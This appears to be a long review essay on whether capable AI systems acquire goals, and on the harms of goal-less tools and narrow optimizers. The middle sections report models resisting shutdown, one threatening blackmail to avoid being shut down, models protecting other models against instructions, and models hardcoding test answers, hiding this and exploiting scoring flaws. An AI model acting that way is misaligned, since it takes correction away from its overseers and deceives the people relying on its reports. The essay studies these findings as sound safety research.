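Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that longer tasks require more initiative, and that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem, and hid this from users.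 Both models were still working on an assigned task, but Claude's cheating fits Soares's point about unintended goals, since passing the tests wasn't quite what the users wanted.

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that a language model can suggest good ways to get X, and adapt them to every new obstacle, without wanting X in a sense that matters for safety. Someone who changes the prompt changes what the system works toward. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't control so easily, so Christiano thinks Soares switches between two meanings of "want".

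Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop an opponent from flipping over the board. Its search covers only obstacles on the board, so those are the only ones it avoids. A system managing a hospital's move would have to consider a much larger range of obstacles, possibly including its own shutdown. The chess program therefore shows that a system can plan far ahead without resisting interference, but a system that plans for a wider range of obstacles might still resist it.

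Several commenters also suggested running a model in a loop like the hospital scaffold's, so that no single answer requires a lasting goal. Soares's argument is still convincing for the loop as a whole, but it doesn't show that the model inside has a goal that would persist after a new prompt.

### Means that serve almost any end

Soares's worry about shutdown depends on instrumental goals, which a system pursues as means to something else. Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some of these would help with almost any final goal. A system can't shorten queues, make paperclips or cure a disease if somebody has switched it off. Money, computing power and information are also useful for most purposes.

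In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent usually has more than one goal. Staying running may help a hospital controller shorten queues but conflict with another of its goals, such as respecting the staff's decisions. Its choice then depends on how much weight each goal has, which the general argument leaves open.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more precise result about agents that can influence their own shutdown. Suppose an agent expects to earn 100 if it keeps running and 20 if someone shuts it down. The chance that someone presses the shutdown button is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, and interfering is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, so the agent interferes. If it expected more from being shut down than from running, it would try to get the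 button pressed.

Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care how it treated the shutdown button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when asked. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing might do harm, which lowers the value of interfering with the button. The theorem therefore describes what some agents would do, but it doesn't settle whether training produces such agents.

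### The money pump

Coherence theorems are another reason to expect capable systems to pursue goals. Suppose the hospital's software prefers roster B to roster A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $10 for each switch to a roster it prefers. It will switch from A to B, then to C, then back to A. It will then have the roster it started with and $30 less, and it will be willing to make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

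John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. One condition rules out circular preferences like the software's. Another, completeness, is that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or values them equally. The argument for goals is that a capable system would avoid being exploited, so it would satisfy the conditions and therefore act like a maximizer.

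In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this conclusion rules out almost nothing. Even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. So learning that a system maximizes something doesn't help predict whether it will resist shutdown.

Thornley argued in 2023 that incomplete preferences needn't lead to exploitation either. Suppose the software prefers roster X to roster X−, which is the same except for slightly longer waits. It has no preference between roster Y, which saves overtime, and either of the other two. It might swap X for Y and then Y for X−, ending up with a worse roster than it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it would refuse X− after giving up X. The philosopher Adam Bales has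 also argued that avoiding exploitation doesn't imply maximizing expected utility.

A defender of the coherence argument could reply to Shah by considering only utility functions about things people care about, such as waiting times. The claim would then be informative, but the theorems would no longer support it, because they don't specify what a utility function must be about. The defender could reply to Thornley that software following his rule has to remember what it turned down, and that after giving up X it behaves as though it preferred Y to X−. It may therefore look more like a maximizer from outside as its history gets longer.

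Incomplete preferences can also make an agent perform worse. As Thorstad reports, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used an idea of Thornley's to train simple agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to keep itself running longer. In one small grid, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button first to get five steps. The trained agents choose between the two lengths at random. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short game 1, they would average 50.5, while an ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. The trained agents are safer in one respect but worse at the task, and Thorstad notes that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

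So the theorems don't show that capable systems will have goals that matter. Researchers have to observe the systems to find out, which requires a way to measure goal pursuit.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. In their main example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It smells where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. For a single choice among n options, its score for wanting cheese is

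the highest value of E[ln p(choice) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(choice) is the probability that a model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives to what the real mouse does, and E averages over the real mouse's behavior. The models range from a hopeless cheese-seeker to a perfect one, and the score uses the one that predicts the mouse best. If the mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does too, which gives 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Subtracting the value for pure guessing, ln 0.5 = −0.69, gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

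The measure avoids the problem of the twitching robot if researchers choose the right outcomes. A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so a robot whose twitches don't change the queue scores 0 for pursuing short queues. But any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goals in terms of the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

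They also tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal area near a cliff. When they enlarged the area from one square to four, an optimal agent scored lower on the measure. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, because many policies succeed without aiming at it. By the same reasoning, success at a long task with many obstacles should be strong evidence, as Soares says.

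But the measure can't always distinguish an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a controller can affect next week's queue only through tomorrow's staffing, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward the staffing as toward the queue. A system that stays switched on to finish a job could look just like one that values staying on.

### How hard language models try

A system can fail at a long task because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these with a ratio:

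goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm if it took enough care, but it builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3 because it gained 2 of the 3 cm its skill allowed over random choices. A weak model that does its best can therefore score 1, well above a strong model that doesn't.

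Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks. Height measurements were noisy, but the models could repeat them. One task was to build the tallest tower, and another was to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height. Other versions added stacking the blocks, with random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia text as distractions. The researchers measured each ability separately, then simulated how well a model would do if it used those abilities fully.

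Most models fell short, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. GPT-4o could stack blocks almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than other models on the larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

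The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that persistence is partly a stable property of a model, separate from its other abilities. It also gives Soares some support, because a developer who wants better results on long tasks has a reason to train for persistence. But the experiments covered only goals that the prompt supplied, so a model that preferred short answers, for instance, would appear to be making little effort.

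These models are more than a year old. Newer ones can work for much longer, according to measurements by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### From thirty seconds to twelve hours

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these values:

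| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the growth mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is close to what Soares means by steering around obstacles.

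The highest time horizon estimates are very uncertain because METR had few tasks that the best models couldn't do. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A tenfold increase in time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

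METR reported in 2025 that some models had cheated by exploiting flaws in the scoring code instead of doing the task. A model's measured time horizon therefore depends partly on how METR counts such attempts.

The tasks also contain fewer obstacles than the hospital move. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. Someone could do well on them without the stubborn steering that Soares describes.

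In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress continued, but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than those they can handle on such tests.

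Even so, an increase from 30 seconds to 12 hours is more than a thousandfold. If skill at long tasks brought lasting goals, some signs of them might be visible by now. Researchers have looked for such signs by threatening to shut models down.

### Staying on to finish the job

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

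When researchers told the models in the prompt to allow the shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The models might have learned a drive to survive, been confused by conflicting instructions, or been too eager to finish the task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate these explanations in a similar setting, using a stricter test that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these results, each from 1,000 runs:

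| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

A strong drive to survive doesn't easily explain the last two rows. Replacement is a greater threat than an ordinary shutdown, and a model with a drive to keep running would still have it after finishing its problems. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearer instructions. However, the researchers didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted the most.

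Confusion and eagerness are harder to tell apart. When Gemini didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress, which fits both. Grok 4's 72% suggests eagerness, because the instruction to allow the shutdown seems clear enough. Schlatter's team also attributes much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general motive to survive.

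A commenter on Google DeepMind's post points out that the two explanations based on the task still involve an instrumental goal. The model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The commenter adds that developers can forbid this behavior in the prompt but can't list every harmful means in advance. In reply, one of the researchers distinguishes a model that avoids shutdown to complete the present task from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. He thinks the experiment gives no additional evidence of general self-preservation.

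### Goals that outlast the task

Together, the time horizons and the shutdown experiments are good evidence that models can persist on an assigned task, sometimes against the wishes of the people who assigned it. This persistence can do harm by itself, as the 2026 incidents with autonomous agents suggest. A model would show a goal that outlasts the task only if it kept pursuing the same thing after finishing, or across unrelated tasks and prompts.

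There are some hints that skill at long tasks brings goals of its own. Bengio described models that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other models, which is hard to explain as eagerness to finish a task. Thorstad also recounts a test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair. That looks more like self-preservation than skipping a shutdown to solve math problems does, though the model might have been protecting the work it had been given. Models may also recognize that a test is staged. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

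Christiano rejects Soares's link between long tasks and wanting. He expects lasting goals to come from training in which a model earns high reward in a wide variety of situations. Such a model may come to want reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied it in training. That goal would carry over to the next task, whereas the goal of solving a set of math problems ends once they are solved. On his account, the danger depends more on how varied and successful the training is than on how long each task lasts, so a long time horizon would be a poor warning sign.

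## Dangers of broad systems that pursue no goals

A system that knows a great deal and pursues no goals of its own would have no reason to resist shutdown, but people could still use it to do harm. Its answers could also change the events they describe, and people may act on answers they can't check.

### Novices in a laboratory

One fear is that broad systems will give dangerous skills to people who lack them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use leading language models and the internet, and the others could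 use only the internet.

The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models gave no measurable advantage on the main test, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a sizable one. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with models did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis added afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

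The models also date from mid-2025. They included o3 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available partway through the trial. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial didn't test those safeguards.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite safeguards. The contrast suggests that physical skill was a large part of the obstacle in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. That obstacle could shrink if later systems connect to tools that automate laboratory work, which is partly why Hong and colleagues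 warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Persuasion by volume

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations without telling them whether their partner was a person or an AI model. In most of the experiments, the partner argued for a position on British policy. The models shifted people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

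In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters.

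When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence, but nobody yet knows how weekly conversations would affect people.

### What these chatbots were pursuing

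Neither study tested a system without any goals, because both used finished chatbots instead of pure predictors. In the persuasion study, the prompt also gave each model the goal of changing the other person's mind. In the laboratory study, the participants had the goal and the models answered their questions. The evidence therefore covers only systems whose goals came from people and ended with the conversation.

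A pure predictor might be almost as easy to misuse. Someone could get persuasive text from it by asking it to continue a transcript in which a skilled fundraiser wins a large donation. Persuasion may not require much planning around the listener's reactions if it depends mainly on supplying many claims quickly.

### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

A forecast can do harm even if nobody misuses it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and can make it false. Their reactions can also make a forecast come true. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for both cases, called performative prediction, in which the data depend on which predictor people use.

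Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast about a bank. If the system predicts that failure is likely, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with a probability of 90%. Otherwise it fails with a probability of 5%. Over many such banks, published forecasts of 90% and published forecasts of 5% would both match the rate of failure that followed, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives.

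Knowing that the forecast is self-fulfilling doesn't help an individual depositor much. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that people may bring about a bad outcome because each of them is acting rationally. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw should withdraw too.

Sometimes no honest forecast can lead to the good outcome. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) considers people who decide whether to cooperate after reading a forecast of what the others will do. In one of its examples, the only forecast that comes true is that nobody cooperates, even though another combination of choices would let everyone succeed.

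*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always efficiently find forecasts that stay accurate after people react to them, but it also shows that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose a school predicts that every pupil has a 50% chance of passing, so the teachers spread their help evenly, and half the pupils pass. The forecast was right on average, but the teachers could not use it to tell which pupils needed help.

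### When training rewards the wrong forecast

If developers reward a system for how well its published forecasts match what happens, one of the two forecasts for the bank earns more reward than the other. Suppose they penalize the squared error. An accurate forecast of probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for forecasting a 90% chance of failure and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for forecasting a 5% chance. The system expects a smaller penalty if it predicts survival, which happens to be good for the bank.

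Now suppose the panic is worse, and the bank fails 99% of the time when the newspaper forecasts failure. The penalty for that forecast is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so training now favors the forecast that ruins the bank. In both cases training favors whichever outcome is easier to predict, and the penalty doesn't include the depositors' losses.

The best-scoring forecast can also be false. Suppose the chance of failure is 20% plus half the forecast probability. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate, because 20% + 20% = 40%, and its expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With a forecast of 0%, failure happens 20% of the time and the expected squared error is 0.20, so the system scores better by forecasting that failure is impossible.

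*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast that is less than completely certain is almost never both accurate and the best-scoring one. For yes-or-no questions, developers could choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, but the rule would have to penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can achieve this closeness in general.

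A better method is to adjust the forecast while treating the latest outcomes as fixed. If the system first forecasts 0%, 20% of such banks fail, so it raises its forecast to 20%. Then 30% fail, then 35%, and the forecasts approach the accurate figure of 40%. This removes the reward for steering events, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. For the bank with two accurate forecasts, the method stays with whichever it reaches first, so a system that starts during a panic may keep forecasting panics.

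Scientist AI's designers rule out rewarding a predictor when its published forecasts come true, but a predictor trained their way could still give the 90% forecast and be right.

### An answer that nobody may read

Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. It works like this:

1. Someone asks the oracle a question, and it writes an answer.
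2. With a small probability, a device erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. For the bank, that means 5%, because depositors who hear no forecast don't panic.

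The remedy has several drawbacks. People sometimes have to do without an answer, and they can't ask another oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. The automatic system must be able to check the outcome, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment after the answer is erased. The oracle also learns only from erased answers, so if the device erases one in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

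The answers people do read may also be wrong, because people react to them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error shrank to zero on forecasts that nobody read but not on published ones.

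This kind of error can be welcome when the forecast is a warning. If the oracle forecasts that a bank will fail and regulators respond by rescuing it, the forecast is wrong but useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of risk. It also describes an oracle whose answers are erased only inside its planning model, so people never lose a real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This limit could stop the oracle from writing a manipulative essay, but it wouldn't save the bank, since the word "failure" is enough to start a run.

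### Plans without a stake

If a hospital manager asks a system for the cheapest way to shorten an emergency queue, its list of options might start with turning ambulances away. The system gains nothing if the manager does this, but unless the request or the training covers patients' safety, nothing makes the system leave that option out or mention the deaths it would cause.

A human consultant asked to plan a fraud may refuse, warn the victim or do the work badly, but a system with no preferences about outcomes does none of these things. Developers can add a rule for withholding harmful plans, but a rule based on the effects of answering, like Scientist AI's guardrail, is itself a small amount of goal pursuit.

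Such a rule must also handle users whose intentions are unclear or change. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers advice that helps a defender enough to let them sabotage the attacker. A company that asks how a rival might break into its network could learn enough to break into the rival's network first.

### Answers that people can't check

Ordinary mistakes become more dangerous when people stop looking for them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered questions with access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They said "I don't know" less often than people without the advice, and were less accurate but more confident. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Paying them for accuracy made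 them seek less advice and answer more accurately, but only partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know.

A more reliable system would have misled people less often in these experiments. But people would also have less reason to keep checking its output, so its rare mistakes might spread further before anyone noticed them.

People in the persuasion study were no better at spotting errors. Whether they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

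The laboratory trial gives some reason for optimism. Between the second week and the eighth, people who used language models lowered their estimate of how much the models had helped them, while people without access raised their estimate of how much the models would have helped. The novices could see when their cells died, but a voter who reads a wrong claim about immigration, or a board that follows a wrong ten-year forecast, gets no such correction.

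### Who controls the tool

A system that pursues no goals of its own adds to the power of whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences of persuasive AI are hard to predict, but they describe a possible further shift of influence toward companies, campaigns and governments that can afford the most capable systems. These organizations could use AI to replace professional persuaders instead of just assisting them. That would remove a check on power, since an organization that relies on thousands of people has to keep them willing to do the work.

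Equal access wouldn't solve the whole problem. If both sides of a referendum campaign use the same company's model, that company can influence the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore distinguish power that goes to the users of AI from power that goes to its suppliers.

AI could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals by making persuasion cheaper. Platforms, however, can restrict who reaches an audience. The balance between these effects depends more on prices, laws and competition than on how the models work internally.

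### Planning ability that an agent could borrow

Some people worry that broad tools create a "planning overhang". The phrase comes from "hardware overhang", the idea that computing power could build up until someone finds software that suddenly makes full use of it. Without such tools, the earliest agents would have been poor planners, and people could have learned from their failures. Once good forecasting and planning tools exist, even a crude agent can consult them if it has a goal and a way to ask questions.

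If people will build agents anyway, the argument seems to favor slowing down tools that plan and speeding up agents, so that agents arrive while there is less planning ability for them to use. This is the reverse of one proposed response, which is to restrict agents and promote tools. By the same argument, research that makes tools more reliable could make later agents more dangerous.

The argument is right that a tool's abilities can spread beyond its human users. But speeding up the development of agents in response would be risky, because early agents could do serious harm, and people could use good planning tools to defend themselves. The overhang also has less time to build up now that developers routinely turn new models into agents. It matters most for models that developers keep as tools, and for copies that anyone can download and later connect to an agent.

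### What stops when people stop asking

These dangers differ in how much they depend on human decisions, how fast they can spread and whether people can end them by no longer using the system. The entries below are rough judgments:

| Danger | Human decision needed? | Speed | Effect of no longer asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, to ask and to do the laboratory work | Slow, because hands-on work takes weeks or months | Ends further help, but people keep what they learned |
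| Mass persuasion | Yes, to deploy it | As fast as people can be reached | Ends new persuasion, and most of the old effect fades |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Yes, to publish and react, but nobody has to intend harm | Hours or days | Prevents new forecasts but may not stop a run that has begun |
| Harmful plans on request | Yes, to ask and to carry them out | Depends on the plan | Ends new plans, but existing ones remain usable |
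| Reliance on unchecked answers | Many small decisions to trust an answer | Gradual | Ends the errors, but people may be out of practice |
| Concentration of power | Yes, by whoever controls the system | Months or years | Works only if the controller stops |
| Planning overhang | Yes, to connect an agent | Sudden once an agent is connected | Doesn't help, because the ability remains available |

A system that pursues no goals won't resist being turned off, so its users can always stop using it. But the people in danger are often not the ones using it. A depositor who refuses to read the system's forecast that her bank will fail can still lose her savings if other depositors read it and withdraw their money.

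## Dangers of narrow optimizers, and of breadth and goal pursuit combined

A narrow optimizer pursues one objective very effectively within a limited domain. It can do harm even if nobody acts on its answers, though many never do. The best chess engines beat every human player but are harmless because they can only choose moves. A much simpler trading program can bankrupt its owner within hours because it can spend real money and move prices that other people rely on.

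The danger of a narrow optimizer depends less on its skill than on its reach (how much its actions can change), its speed relative to the people who could stop it, and the gap between its objective and what people want. Chess has almost no gap, because the player wants checkmate. The gap is wider in emergency care, where a short queue is only a proxy, or easier-to-measure stand-in, for good care.

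### How a better optimizer can give a worse result

Suppose doctors spend 20 minutes with each emergency patient, and patients wait two hours on average. The hospital lets software shorten the consultations and judges it only by the average wait. Each minute that it cuts from consultations takes 6 minutes off the wait. But shorter consultations also cause missed diagnoses, a few at first and then many. If cutting x minutes does x² of harm, in units worth one minute of waiting, the true value is 6x − x²:

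| Minutes cut | Average wait | Benefit of shorter wait | Harm from missed diagnoses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 114 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 102 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 84 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 100 | −40 |

A weak program that can cut only 3 minutes does as much good as possible. A stronger one cuts 10 minutes and halves the wait, but leaves patients worse off than having no program. The wait gets shorter in every row, so the problem never shows up in the score. If managers ran a pilot study of small cuts, they would find that care improves as waits get shorter. They would then have good evidence for a proxy that fails outside the range they tested.

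The hospital could add missed diagnoses to the objective, but some of them take months to discover. It could also forbid cuts of more than 3 minutes, so that the stronger program would do no worse than the weak one. That limit works without a better objective, but somebody has to know where to set it.

### Two trading programs

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly it sold.

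Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. On a calm day, heavy trading means plenty of buyers, but a panic also produces heavy trading. The rule was to sell 1,800 contracts if 20,000 had traded in the previous minute, and 5,400 if panic had raised that volume to 60,000.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes while prices fell rapidly. By then, less than 1% of that morning's buy orders remained. The traders who normally act as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts together, so they could absorb only a small part of the sale. The fall spread to other markets, where over 20,000 trades were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

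An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and had nearly recovered about 20 minutes later.

The program wasn't the only cause. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day. The same fund manager had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but people had handled part of it, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This suggests that human involvement helped, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the program from that of a bad day.

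Knight Capital's 2012 loss of more than $460 million came from a software fault and involved no proxy. According to the SEC (2013), the firm had left a defective function in the software that sent its orders to the market, and a faulty update activated it. The software no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

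Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the software with those coming in. Such a check would not have required anyone to understand why the software was failing.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Trading accidents are sudden and obvious, but pricing programs can do harm slowly while working exactly as their owners hoped. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They consistently learned to charge more than competition would normally allow, even though they couldn't communicate.

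The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Suppose two filling stations each earn €600 a day at high prices and €400 a day at competitive ones. A station that undercuts its rival earns €900 on the first day, but the rival then cuts its own prices, and both earn €400 a day for the next five days. The station that undercut earns €2,900 over the six days, compared with €3,600 if it had left its prices alone. In the simulations, the programs gradually returned to high prices after a period of punishment. The result held when Calvano and colleagues varied costs, demand and the number of firms.

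Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had published which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ in other ways too. To account for this, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

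Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 version of their paper that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If better demand forecasts had caused the rise, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors, so the pattern points to weaker competition. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, wrote that the software may have softened competition. The data don't show whether it used punishments like those in the simulations.

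These programs optimize for profit, which is what their owners want. The conflict is between the owners' interests and their customers', so giving the programs a more accurate version of the owners' goal wouldn't resolve it.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

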